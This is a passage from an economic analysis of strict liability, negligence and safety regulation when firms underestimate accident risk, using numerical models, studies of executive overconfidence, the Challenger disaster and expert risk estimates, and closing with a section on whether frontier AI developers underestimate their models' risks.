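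Activity levels, which the 1983 model leaves out, give another reason to keep liability. In the earlier case with a single harm of 100, the right care is 9 and each run of the activity costs society 19. The injurer can again choose among 40 runs worth between 0 and 40 to it. If a regulator requires care of 9 and strict liability continues, the injurer expects each run to cost 9 + 10λ. Without liability, it expects a cost of only 9. The table gives the net social benefit.

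| Perceived share λ | Strict liability alone | Mandate alone | Mandate with strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 | 171 | 221 |
| 0.64 | 200 | 171 | 214 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 171 | 192 |
| 0.04 | −1,092 | 171 | 174 |

The combination does at least as well as either tool alone at every level of optimism, and much better than liability alone for extreme optimists. It falls short of 221 whenever λ is below 1, because an optimist still does too much of the activity. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, by D'Antoni and Tabbach, reaches a similar conclusion about using both for accidents that money can't fully compensate, such as deaths, when potential victims can affect their own exposure.

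This bears on whether a firm that complied with regulation should be safe from suit, a question American courts have struggled with. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that it sometimes should. In their model, courts sometimes mistake a safe firm for an unsafe one, and fear of this discourages activities that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. A regulator can help by assessing designs beforehand, such as those of nuclear plants, and protecting firms from suit if it finds their designs safe.

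If the regulator never approves an unsafe design, protection from liability should be complete. If it sometimes approves one, protection should be complete only when an unsafe plant without extra precautions would still be worth having. Otherwise, the court should award reduced damages, which deter some unsafe plants.

The firms in that model judge their risks correctly. An optimistic firm needs less encouragement because it expects fewer accidents and therefore fewer lawsuits, including mistaken ones. Shielding it from liability also removes its only reason to count any expected harm. In the table above, that would reduce the net benefit at λ = 0.25 from 192 to 171. Optimism weakens the argument for a shield, though the argument may still hold where the wider benefits are large.

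### When firms can't predict what a court will require

Shavell's case for using liability and regulation together depends on firms that escape suit or can't pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason, which is uncertainty about the negligence standard. In their model, set out in a working paper with the same title (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen 1987), a firm chooses its care without knowing exactly what will count as due care. More care makes an accident less likely and also makes the court less likely to find the firm negligent. A firm that is only slightly unsure of the standard takes too much care because of the extra protection from liability, while a firm that is very unsure takes too little.

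A regulatory minimum helps in the second case, and it should be lower than the right level of care. The reason is that the firm assumes no court will accept less than the minimum. Raising the minimum rules out the most lenient standards, so any given level of care becomes more likely to fall short, and the firm responds by going further above the minimum. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, treat the case for joint use as a conjecture and complete the argument.)

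The model can also include optimism. Suppose that h = 100 and that due care is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 14. The right level of care is 9, but an accurate firm chooses 11.2 and an optimistic firm with λ = 0.5 chooses 7.7. Requiring a minimum of 6.5 raises the optimistic firm's care to exactly 9, but it also raises the accurate firm's to 13.1. A firm with λ = 0.25 would take only the required 6.5.

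Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification. The required minimum doesn't depend on what the firm believes, but any care the firm takes above it does. A regulator that counts on firms to do more than it requires is again relying on their estimates of the risk.

Kolstad and colleagues also consider firms that expect a laxer legal standard than the court will apply. They find it hard to explain why only firms would make this mistake. Optimism is one reason, because a firm that works out due care from its own low estimate of the risk will underestimate the care required. Their results suggest that a regulatory minimum is useful for such firms.

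### What enforcement costs

Shavell's article on enforcement costs showed that negligence is usually cheaper to enforce than regulation, because courts examine a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell pointed out in 1983 that in the extreme case, where due care prevents all accidents, liability costs nothing to administer, while regulation still requires inspections.

Suppose it costs 2 to check the care taken in one run. With h = 100, a regulator that checks every run raises the social cost from 19 to 21. A court that checks only after accidents, which happen in a tenth of runs with due care, raises it to 19.2. If the legal standard is known, negligence therefore gets the same care at lower cost from any firm with λ above a quarter. At λ = 0.24, the firm ignores the standard, and the social cost under negligence is 24.7 including the court's checks, which is more than the 21 under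 the mandate.

A negligence rule costs little to enforce because it penalizes firms only after an accident, but for the same reason an optimistic firm discounts the penalty. If the firm thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are, it also thinks it is a tenth as likely to be found negligent. Inspections happen whether or not there has been an accident. If an agency inspects one plant in ten each year and fines violators $40 million, skipping a $3 million precaution costs $4 million in expected fines, whatever the firm's λ. That the expected fine doesn't depend on λ is the best reason for accepting premise 4. A firm may also be too optimistic about avoiding inspections, but it sees many more inspections than accidents.

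### When the regulator is the one who is wrong

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows the average harm and how care reduces risk. Suppose instead that h = 100 and the regulator overestimates the risk fourfold. It then requires care of 19, and the social cost is 19 + 5 = 24. If a strictly liable firm underestimates the risk fourfold, it takes care of 4, and the social cost is also 24 (4 + 20).

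That symmetry holds for p(x) = 1/(1 + x) but not in general. If p(x) = e^(−x), care reduces risk so quickly that a regulator who demands too much wastes little. A fourfold overestimate raises the cost from its minimum of 5.6 to 6.2, while a fourfold underestimate raises it to 7.2. If p(x) = 1/√(1 + x), care reduces risk slowly and the overestimate is worse. It raises the cost from a minimum of 39.7 to 50.3, while the underestimate raises it to 47.5. Whether it is better to err on the side of safety therefore depends on how fast the precaution reduces the risk.

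The table shows how optimistic firms have to be for a regulator's standard to do better than strict liability when the regulator misjudges the risk and can't tell firms apart. With p(x) = 1/(1 + x), it makes no difference whether the regulator's estimate is too high or too low.

| Regulator's error about the risk | Harms of 64 and 144 | Harms of 16 and 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ below 0.67 | λ below 0.32 |
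| Twofold | λ below 0.45 | λ below 0.26 |
| Fourfold | λ below 0.23 | λ below 0.16 |

Premise 5 thus depends on both the regulator's estimate of the risk and the firms' own estimates. A regulator whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two is accurate enough to improve on firms that estimate the risk at a quarter of its true level, but not on firms that estimate it at half.

Regulation does worse if the regulator takes its estimate from the firms. With harms of 64 and 144, a standard based on an industry's λ of 0.25 would require care of 4.1 and lead to an average social cost of 24.5, compared with 24 under strict liability. In this model, a regulator that uses the industry's estimate does worse than strict liability whatever λ is, because its standard reflects the firms' optimism and also treats them all alike.

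Standards can also go out of date. If a regulator correctly requires a care level of 4 when the harm is 25, and the harm then rises to 100 while the rule stays the same, the social cost is 24. A moderately optimistic firm (λ = 0.5) under strict liability would have chosen a care level of only 2.5 at the start, which is worse than the standard. But if it noticed the increase in harm, it would raise its care to 6.1, and the social cost would be 20.2.

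### Evidence on regulators' errors

The best-documented examples come from Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, explain that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the cancer risk at a site by multiplying high values for several quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical and how often people are exposed to it.

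When a risk estimate multiplies four quantities, each set at its 95th percentile, the chance that the true risk is as high as the estimate is about 1 in 2,000 if the quantities are independent and lognormal with the same spread. Viscusi and Gayer put the chance at 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, but that is the chance that all four quantities are so high at once, and the product could be equally large in other ways. The estimate is still far too high on average. Viscusi and Gayer cite a study of Superfund assessments in which more than two-thirds of the estimates for soil and groundwater were above the 99th percentile of the true distribution of risk.

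The agency also gave risks to people who might one day live at a site the same weight as risks to current residents. It justified one cleanup as protecting children who might eat the soil, but the site was an unoccupied swamp. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is "clean"?*, found that cleanup at most of the 150 sites they studied would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer, at a cost of more than $100 million per case.

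Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, found that at 130 sites the risk levels EPA regulators aimed for depended largely on political factors and on biases in how people perceive risk, including the availability heuristic. Knowingly using high estimates out of caution wouldn't produce that pattern.

Superfund doesn't show that regulators overestimate risks in general, because it is one programme that deals with past pollution under strong public pressure. A regulator that judged risks by how easily examples come to mind would overestimate a hazard that had been in the news and might, like the firms, miss one that had never caused an accident. There is some evidence that experience helps. Viscusi and Gayer report a survey in which judges estimated the risks of various causes of death more accurately than the public did, though with the same kinds of error.

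Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, offer a model of why biases might last longer in agencies than in firms. (They wrote part of the article while working at the US Federal Trade Commission.) Their regulator answers to a politician who wants policies that win support quickly. It chooses a weighted average:

(θ · best policy + (1 − θ)φ · expedient policy) / (θ + (1 − θ)φ)

Here θ is how much the regulator cares about long-run welfare, and φ is how much the politician can reward or punish it. Suppose the right level of care is 9 and a politician wants 19 after a widely reported accident. If θ = 0.5 and φ = 1, the regulator requires 14, halfway between the two, which raises the social cost from 19 to 20.7. The same formula can represent *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. If the politician depends on the industry and wants a level of 4, the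 regulator requires 6.5, and the social cost is 19.8.

Cooper and Kovacic assume that a regulator's own biases push it towards the expedient policy, and they concede that this comes close to assuming their conclusion. Their account is an argument without measurements. So is Viscusi and Gayer's account of regulatory capture, which relies on the theory that a few producers with a lot at stake will lobby harder than many citizens with a little at stake each.

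Cooper and Kovacic's stronger argument is that regulators get slower feedback on their mistakes than firms do. A firm that sets the wrong price soon loses money. A rule can take years to get through drafting and appeals, and by the time its effects are visible, the official responsible may have left. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behavioural Government* notes that American agencies rarely check what their rules achieved. It also finds some evidence that regulators are overconfident and short-sighted, though it calls the literature limited.

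Firms get poor feedback on rare accidents. A firm with a 2% chance of an accident each year will wait 50 years on average to see one. An agency that oversees 50 such firms will see about one a year, so it has a better chance of noticing that the industry's estimates of the risk are too low. But it has to collect the data and be willing to revise its rules. Cooper and Kovacic suggest that agencies appoint a second team to argue against each proposal, and that legislatures reward agencies for results instead of the number of cases and rules they produce.

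### Mandates, licences and duties to test

An ex ante rule can require a firm to take a precaution, get permission for the activity, or gather information, and these requirements correct different errors.

| What the injurer gets wrong | Mandated precaution | Licence | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives a fixed fraction of the risk | Corrects care | Can stop excess activity | Helps if the results change its estimate |
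| Underestimates the risk by a small constant amount | Unnecessary, since care is already right | Can stop excess activity | Helps if the test reveals the cause it overlooked |
| Ignores small probabilities | Corrects too little care but not too much | Can stop excess activity | Does little if the firm still considers the risk negligible |
| Has never thought of the danger | Works if the regulator has thought of it | Works if the regulator has thought of it | Works if the test is broad enough to find it |
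| Thinks enough care would prevent every accident | Does nothing, since care is already above the minimum | Can stop excess activity | Helps if it shows that some accidents are unavoidable |

A mandate requires the regulator to know which precaution is worth its cost, but it works without the firm's agreement, even when the firm's λ is close to zero.

A licence is the only one of the three that acts directly on activity. Take the precaution-optimist from earlier, who spends 7 on care and thinks a run costs 15 when it actually costs society 51.5. If a run is worth 30 to it, it goes ahead, and society loses 21.5. No minimum level of care would prevent this, but a regulator could refuse permission if it knew both what the activity was worth and what it risked. With poor estimates, the regulator could block worthwhile activity or permit harmful activity. A licence also controls only what it covers,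 so permission to open a plant doesn't restrict how much the plant produces unless the regulator attaches a limit.

A regulator needs less information to impose a duty to test, because it has to know only that a hazard is worth looking for. Suppose the evidence indicates a 50% chance that a new product has a defect, and the defect would create a 20% chance of $100 million in harm. A $2 million test would reveal the defect, and an $8 million repair would remove it.

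| Policy | Expected cost if the defect is 50% likely | Expected cost if it is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 million | $2 million |
| Repair without testing | $8 million | $8 million |
| Test, and repair if necessary | $6 million | $2.8 million |

A strictly liable firm that thinks the defect is 10% likely does nothing. If a rule makes it test and the test finds the defect, the firm expects to pay $20 million in damages and makes the repair even though no rule requires it. So a duty to test can correct optimism about whether a hazard exists and leave liability to provide the incentive to repair it.

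Requiring a firm to look for hazards isn't enough if the firm also underestimates the chance that a known hazard will cause an accident. Suppose a defect creates an expected liability of $20 million and would take $8 million to fix. A firm that perceives only 30% of the chance of an accident expects to pay $6 million, so it won't fix the defect. That firm needs a mandated repair, or a regulator that can withhold a licence after seeing the test results. The rule should therefore also require the firm to report what it finds.

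Under American drug regulation, as Kolstad and colleagues describe it, manufacturers must carry out specified tests before the Food and Drug Administration will license a drug, and they remain liable for harm after it goes on sale.

### Whether an optimist loses from a mandate

Eric Posner raises a different objection in *Probability Errors*. An optimist who sees no danger sees no benefit in a required precaution and will only ever regard it as a burden. If policy should make people better off, it seems odd to impose a precaution on someone who will see it that way.

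The objection is strongest when the optimist is also the potential victim. A motorcyclist who is sure he won't crash notices only the discomfort of a compulsory helmet. Viscusi and Gayer similarly criticise agencies for justifying American energy-efficiency rules mainly by claiming that consumers choose appliances and cars irrationally. The buyer pays for the more efficient model and receives most of the savings, but may not want that trade.

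An optimistic rider expects no benefit from a helmet, but some optimistic riders do crash, and then it matters whether they are wearing one. The discomfort of wearing a helmet is real and a regulator should count it. But the rider's belief that he won't crash is a prediction and, unlike his dislike of helmets, it can be false.

The objection is much weaker when strangers bear the harm. With h = 100, suppose a strictly liable firm with λ = 0.04 is required to raise its care from 1 to 9. It spends 8 more and thinks this reduces its expected damages by 1.6, so it considers itself 6.4 worse off. The true social cost, including the firm's spending on care, falls from 51 to 19. The firm underestimates a benefit to other people, who receive it whether or not the firm believes in it. The result would reverse only if the firm's annoyance at having to comply added more than 32 per run to the social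 cost.

The objection would also apply to a firm that estimates the risk accurately. Without liability, a mandate to protect its neighbours only imposes a cost on such a firm, and nobody thinks this is a reason to let it pollute. An optimistic firm differs only in sincerely thinking that its neighbours are safe. If the evidence allows its estimate, that is a reason to doubt the figure of 51 and perhaps to require less precaution. But the neighbours may reasonably hold a higher estimate of the risk, and they are the ones who would suffer the accident.

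## Evidence that firms and managers underestimate accident risk

How much a mandate improves on liability depends on how small a firm's perceived share λ is. Evidence for premise 1, that injurers underestimate the probability of an accident, must therefore show how large the underestimate is. However, most research on optimism studies how individuals judge risks to themselves, while the models concern how firms judge risks to others.

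### Individuals and their own risks

In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, students on average thought themselves more likely than their peers to experience good events, such as professional recognition, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as a stomach ulcer. A year later, Ola Svenson reported that 88% of a group of American drivers considered themselves safer than the typical driver. Many people have taken answers like these as proof of bias, since 88% of drivers can't be in the safer half.

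Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that such answers alone do not prove overconfidence. In their example, a third of drivers have an 80% chance of an accident in a given period, a third have a 40% chance, and a third never have accidents. No driver knows at first which group they belong to. After one period, 60% of drivers have had no accident. Each of them should now estimate their chance of an accident in the next period at about 22%, compared with 40% for the average driver. So 60% of drivers rate themselves safer than average, and their reasoning is correct. Similarly, if 2% of chemical plants have a serious accident each year, the managers of the other 98% have weak evidence that their plants are safer than average.

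People may still be overconfident. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) ran two experiments with a stricter test and found that people rated themselves higher than a rational population could. But the task was an easy quiz, which differs greatly from judging the risk of an explosion.

*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) describes a similar problem with Weinstein's method. Suppose one person in twenty is certain to get a disease, everyone else is immune, and everyone knows which they are. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, nineteen correctly answer −3 and the other correctly answers +3. The average answer is −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that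 controlled for such effects and found no remaining optimism.

The direction of the error also varies with how common the event is. According to *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, people comparing themselves with others think mostly about their own chances and neglect everyone else's. They therefore conclude that they are less likely than the average person to suffer rare misfortunes and more likely to suffer common ones. A manager who reasoned this way would be optimistic about rare accidents, such as explosions, and pessimistic about common ones, such as sprained ankles.

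Even then, the optimism would be relative to other firms. A firm that puts its own accident probability at 10% and its rivals' at 20% thinks it is safer than they are, but if its true probability is 5%, it overestimates its own risk and its λ is 2. To estimate λ, researchers need both the firm's stated probability and its true one.

### Managers who are too sure of their forecasts

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from financial executives over ten years. For each forecast, the executive gave a range meant to contain the market's return 80% of the time. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time.

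Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, studied 14,800 forecasts of one-year returns by chief financial officers. The forecasts were right on average, so the executives weren't optimistic in the usual sense, but they underestimated how far returns could stray from their forecasts.

This kind of error can still make an injurer underestimate a disaster. Suppose the highest flood a dam will face follows a normal distribution, with an average of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 3. Each metre of height costs 1, and a flood over the top does 100 of harm. The right height is 16.8 metres, which leaves about a 1% chance of disaster. An owner who knows the average but thinks the standard deviation is 1.1, an error about as large as the executives' 36% implies, builds to only 13 metres. The owner believes the remaining risk is 0.4%, when it is really 16%,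 and so thinks extra height would add almost no safety once the wall is well above the average flood.

Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were too sure about the stock market were also too sure about their own firms' prospects, and that their firms invested and borrowed more. The comparison with accident risk is loose, because nobody can take precautions against a fall in the market as they can against a flood.

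### Overconfident executives and accidents

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by how long they held options to buy their company's shares. Most chief executives already have much of their wealth tied up in the company, so they usually benefit from exercising the options as soon as they are allowed to and the price is favourable. One who holds on to them probably expects the share price to keep rising. Malmendier and Tate linked such overconfidence to heavier investment and to takeovers that create less value.

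Studies disagree about how overconfident chief executives affect workplace safety. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates at firms with overconfident chief executives, and traced them to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was weaker where unions were strong or corporate governance was effective.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, found fewer accidents at firms with overconfident chief executives. They used American data from 1992 to 2015, in which about 22% of firms had an industrial accident each year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chief executive's confidence was associated with a fall of 2.1 percentage points in accidents. The fall was 14 points at firms short of cash and 19 at firms that had trouble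 borrowing. They attribute this to overconfident executives buying new machinery, which is usually safer, even when money is tight.

Both results could be right, since an executive might replace old machines and also overwork the staff. But neither is much evidence about λ, because an executive who holds on to share options reveals a belief about the share price, not about accidents. And if an executive's enthusiasm for new machinery happens to improve safety, that doesn't show that the executive overestimates the value of precautions.

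Banerjee and colleagues' study complicates the case for outside directors as a check on insiders' optimism. They report that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required more outside directors, restrained overconfident executives' spending and so weakened the link between their confidence and lower accident rates.

The evidence on environmental harm is mixed too. Andrikopoulos, Khoo and colleagues, in *CFO overconfidence, environmental violations, and firm performance*, found more violations at firms with overconfident finance chiefs. Their data covered American firms from 2006 to 2022, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Over confidence in finance bosses leads to environmental rule breaking*. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?*, found a similar pattern for chief executives of Chinese listed companies between 2004 and 2016. But Das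 and Saha, in a sample of 1,600 American firms, found lower greenhouse gas emissions at those with optimistic chief executives.

None of these outcomes is quite an accident. A firm that breaks an environmental rule may know exactly what harm it is doing and be optimistic only about its chances of escaping punishment. Greenhouse gas emissions are a certain result of production.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

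The best-known case with recorded estimates of accident risk is the Space Shuttle. In January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

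An official responsible for launch safety found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

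Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

These figures don't divide neatly into careful engineers and careless managers, because the engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer and the only private firm in the table, put the risk 10 times as high as NASA's management did. Engineers at Marshall put it 33 times as high as Rocketdyne's engineers did.

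Later analysis suggests that the engineers were too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to work out the risk at each stage, and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that analysis's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. Relative to that figure, the engineers' λ was about 0.12 and the managers' about 0.00012.

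But the analysis draws on what NASA learned from its accidents, and nobody could have known all of that in 1985. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed risk assessment just before *Challenger* would have found only a fifth of the true risk. That would put the best available estimate at around 1 in 50 or 1 in 60. The engineers' estimate was fairly close to that, so most of their error came from missing information, but the managers' estimate was still too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

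Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, which would be concealment, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would be optimism. Some evidence favours optimism, because officials relied on the same reasoning in NASA's own reviews before each flight. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut to its full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared the erosion to a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam, which wouldn't be considered a safety margin either.

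This error reduces care, because an official who thinks eroded rings have a threefold safety margin sees little reason to delay a launch or redesign the joint.

NASA did judge some risks well. A separate group worked alongside its software developers to find errors in their code, treated any error it found as serious, and studied how it had arisen. Feynman rated this system very highly and saw no sign of standards slipping. So an organisation can judge one hazard well and another badly, depending on who checks the work.

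NASA is also a public agency. A commission investigated it only because a shuttle had exploded. Organisations that judge their risks well rarely face such investigations, so the *Challenger* case can't show how common errors of this size are.

### Experts' estimates in other industries

Nuclear power provides more operating experience to compare with predictions. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American study from the 1970s, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or four times the predicted rate. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. With so few accidents, chance could explain some of the gap. If the prediction had been right, the probability of three or more melts in 15,000 reactor-years would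 have been about 4%.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared rockets' early failure rates with the risk from hazards engineers already understood. Total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and three times for the American Atlas. The two were almost equal for the Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. This suggests that experts' λ may be between 0.1 and 0.3 for a new technology and close to 1 for a familiar one. But these figures probably exaggerate the error, since they looked mainly at programmes with a history of serious accidents or near misses.

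An expert who misses a hazard, like the plant operator who forgot about plane crashes, makes a different mistake from a proportional optimist. The expert can still take the right care over the hazards they know about, but undervalues looking for ones they haven't thought of.

### Laboratory experiments on liability

Experiments can test more directly whether optimists take less care under liability. In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016) had 160 students in Strasbourg play a strictly liable firm for ten rounds. In each round a student had 80 units of money and could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 on preventing an accident. Only some students knew the exact odds of an accident. Some groups had to pay for all the harm, while others had to pay only up to the money they had left.

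The researchers measured optimism with a questionnaire and with choices between a sure loss and a gamble with unknown odds. They designed the version with unknown odds so that optimists should take more care, because optimists would believe more strongly that prevention works. Optimists spent slightly more on prevention on average, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests and disappeared once the researchers controlled for other traits. Students who had just had an accident spent more in the next round.

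This is weak evidence against premise 1, because the experiment measured optimism as a general trait rather than the students' estimates of how likely an accident was. The accidents also weren't rare. For students who knew the odds, the chance of an accident was 87% if they spent nothing and still 9% if they spent the maximum.

An experiment by Pannequin and Ropaul (2015) supports the earlier finding that negligence is less sensitive to errors than strict liability. When participants didn't know the exact odds, they spent the right amount on limiting the harm under negligence but not under strict liability, whether they liked or disliked such ambiguity.

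Experiments have also tested whether people treat a risk to others as they would a risk to themselves. In theory, a strictly liable injurer and an uncompensated victim who face the same loss should take the same care. *Injurers versus Victims* (Guerra and Parisi 2022) found qualified support for this, but *Accident Aversion* (Guerra and Parisi 2024) found that injurers and victims took different amounts of care when they faced the same risk. So even if Weinstein's students were optimistic about their own health, they might not be equally optimistic about harming somebody else.

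### Why organisations might correct the error, and why they might not

Unlike individuals, firms can correct a mistaken view of risk by hiring specialists or buying insurance. Suppose an insurer can observe a firm's care and charges the true expected harm, p(x)h, as a premium. The firm then minimises x + p(x)h whatever it believes about the risk, and takes the right care. But an optimistic firm may not want the insurance. With h = 100, a firm with λ = 0.25 takes care of 4 and thinks its expected damages are 5, so a fair premium of 20 looks far too high. Insurance corrects this firm only if somebody makes the firm buy it and the insurer has better data on the risk than the firm does.

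Firms also learn from losses. Boutros and colleagues found that finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges after the market surprised them, though the ranges remained too narrow. But the finance chiefs got a result every year, and disasters are much rarer, so firms have fewer chances to learn from them. Education News Canada (2026) describes a study of more than 500 chief executives in which those who had lived through a disaster ran safer workplaces. That fits the availability heuristic, although the experience might instead have made them care more about safety without changing their estimates of the risk.

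A good safety record may provide little evidence about accident risk, as the Shuttle program illustrates. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, NASA had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. If the managers' figure was right, the chance was almost 100%. The 24 safe flights were therefore very weak evidence about which figure was right. The eroded O-rings were much better evidence, but the officials found them reassuring. Hamlin found that the risk fell significantly only after events such as the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had revealed its sources.

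Promotion can make things worse by favoring managers who skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a company has 100 divisions, each of which can run the $3 million test that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 15% to 10%. Half the managers run it and half skip it. Skipping it costs the company an average of $2 million per division, but in a typical year about 42 of the 50 managers who skip it have no accident and report the highest profits. If the company promotes the 30 most profitable managers, all of them will almost certainly have skipped the test.

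Some evidence suggests that companies favour overoptimistic managers. Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025), in *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, studied managers whose mothers had probably been exposed to pollution during pregnancy, which may affect a person's later attitude to risk. Firms promoted these managers to chief executive disproportionately often. Once in charge, they borrowed more and made more unrelated acquisitions, with worse results, and these effects reversed when such a chief executive died suddenly. Rau and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits overoptimism better than overconfidence in one's own judgment. They measured financial risks, so extending their findings to accidents is a guess.

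The legal scholar Donald Langevoort argued in *Organized Illusions* (1997) that shared optimism may also benefit a company by keeping employees motivated and making outsiders more willing to trust the company. Subordinates then have reasons to report good news, and managers to believe it. If he is right, competition won't necessarily eliminate this optimism, since a firm might gain more from its employees' enthusiasm than it loses in rare accidents.

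### Why the firm that goes first tends to be optimistic

Premise 1 can be true of the firm that matters even if firms in general have no bias. Suppose several firms independently estimate the risk of a new activity, and the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead first. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the typical error is about one doubling, so that roughly two-thirds of estimates fall between half the true risk and twice the true risk. (Formally, the errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of one doubling. The averages below are geometric, so an estimate of half the true risk and one of twice the true risk cancel out.)

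| Number of firms | Average of the lowest estimate, as a share of the true risk | Chance that the lowest estimate is below a quarter of the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 21% |

With five firms, the one that goes first typically perceives about 45% of the risk. If it is a proportional optimist and h = 100, its level of care under strict liability is 5.7 instead of 9. It would still meet a negligence standard it knew in advance, because its λ is above a quarter. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

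The effect is smaller if the firms share evidence and so make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, the lowest estimate averages 0.57 times the true risk. The effect is also smaller if the first firm goes ahead for some reason other than a low risk estimate, such as having more money or expecting larger profits.

A firm could correct for the effect by asking why its rivals were holding back. If they had seen the same opportunity and stayed out because they thought it too dangerous, the firm should raise its own estimate of the risk. The firms could also pool their estimates. The geometric average of five independent estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4, instead of 2 for a single estimate, and no firm would go ahead merely because its own figure was the lowest. Pooling wouldn't correct an error that all five firms shared,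 such as overlooking the same hazard.

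## Whether frontier AI developers underestimate the risks of their models

The first company to release a dangerous model may be an optimist even if the industry as a whole is unbiased, but that doesn't show that today's frontier AI developers are optimistic. Developers might underestimate the danger of advanced AI in general, the danger of their own models, or the chance that their precautions will fail. An error about AI in general needn't affect how much care a developer takes. If a developer pays only for harm that its own models cause, its care depends on how dangerous it thinks those models are and how much it thinks its precautions help.

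### Leaders' estimates of the danger from AI in general

Some heads of AI companies say the danger is high. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, spoke in February 2025 of a 20% chance of annihilation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023. He has given a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. The gap between Hinton's two figures suggests that none of these estimates is very precise.

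Most outside estimates are lower. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control was 5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave a median of 0.38%.

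These surveys are older than the leaders' statements, and "really badly" may include outcomes short of extinction, so the ratio between the figures means little. Leaders who think the danger is small may also see no reason to publish a number. Still, the leaders who give figures don't seem to think AI is safer than outsiders do.

Developers who recognize the risk from the industry as a whole could still be too optimistic about their own companies. Suppose five equally dangerous developers all accept a 20% chance that one of them will cause a catastrophe, but each puts its own chance of causing one at 1%. Those five estimates add up to only 5%, which is inconsistent with the 20% they all accept. If the 20% is correct, each developer creates a risk of about 4% and perceives a quarter of it (λ = 0.25). To test for this, a researcher would need every developer's estimate of both the overall risk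 and its own.

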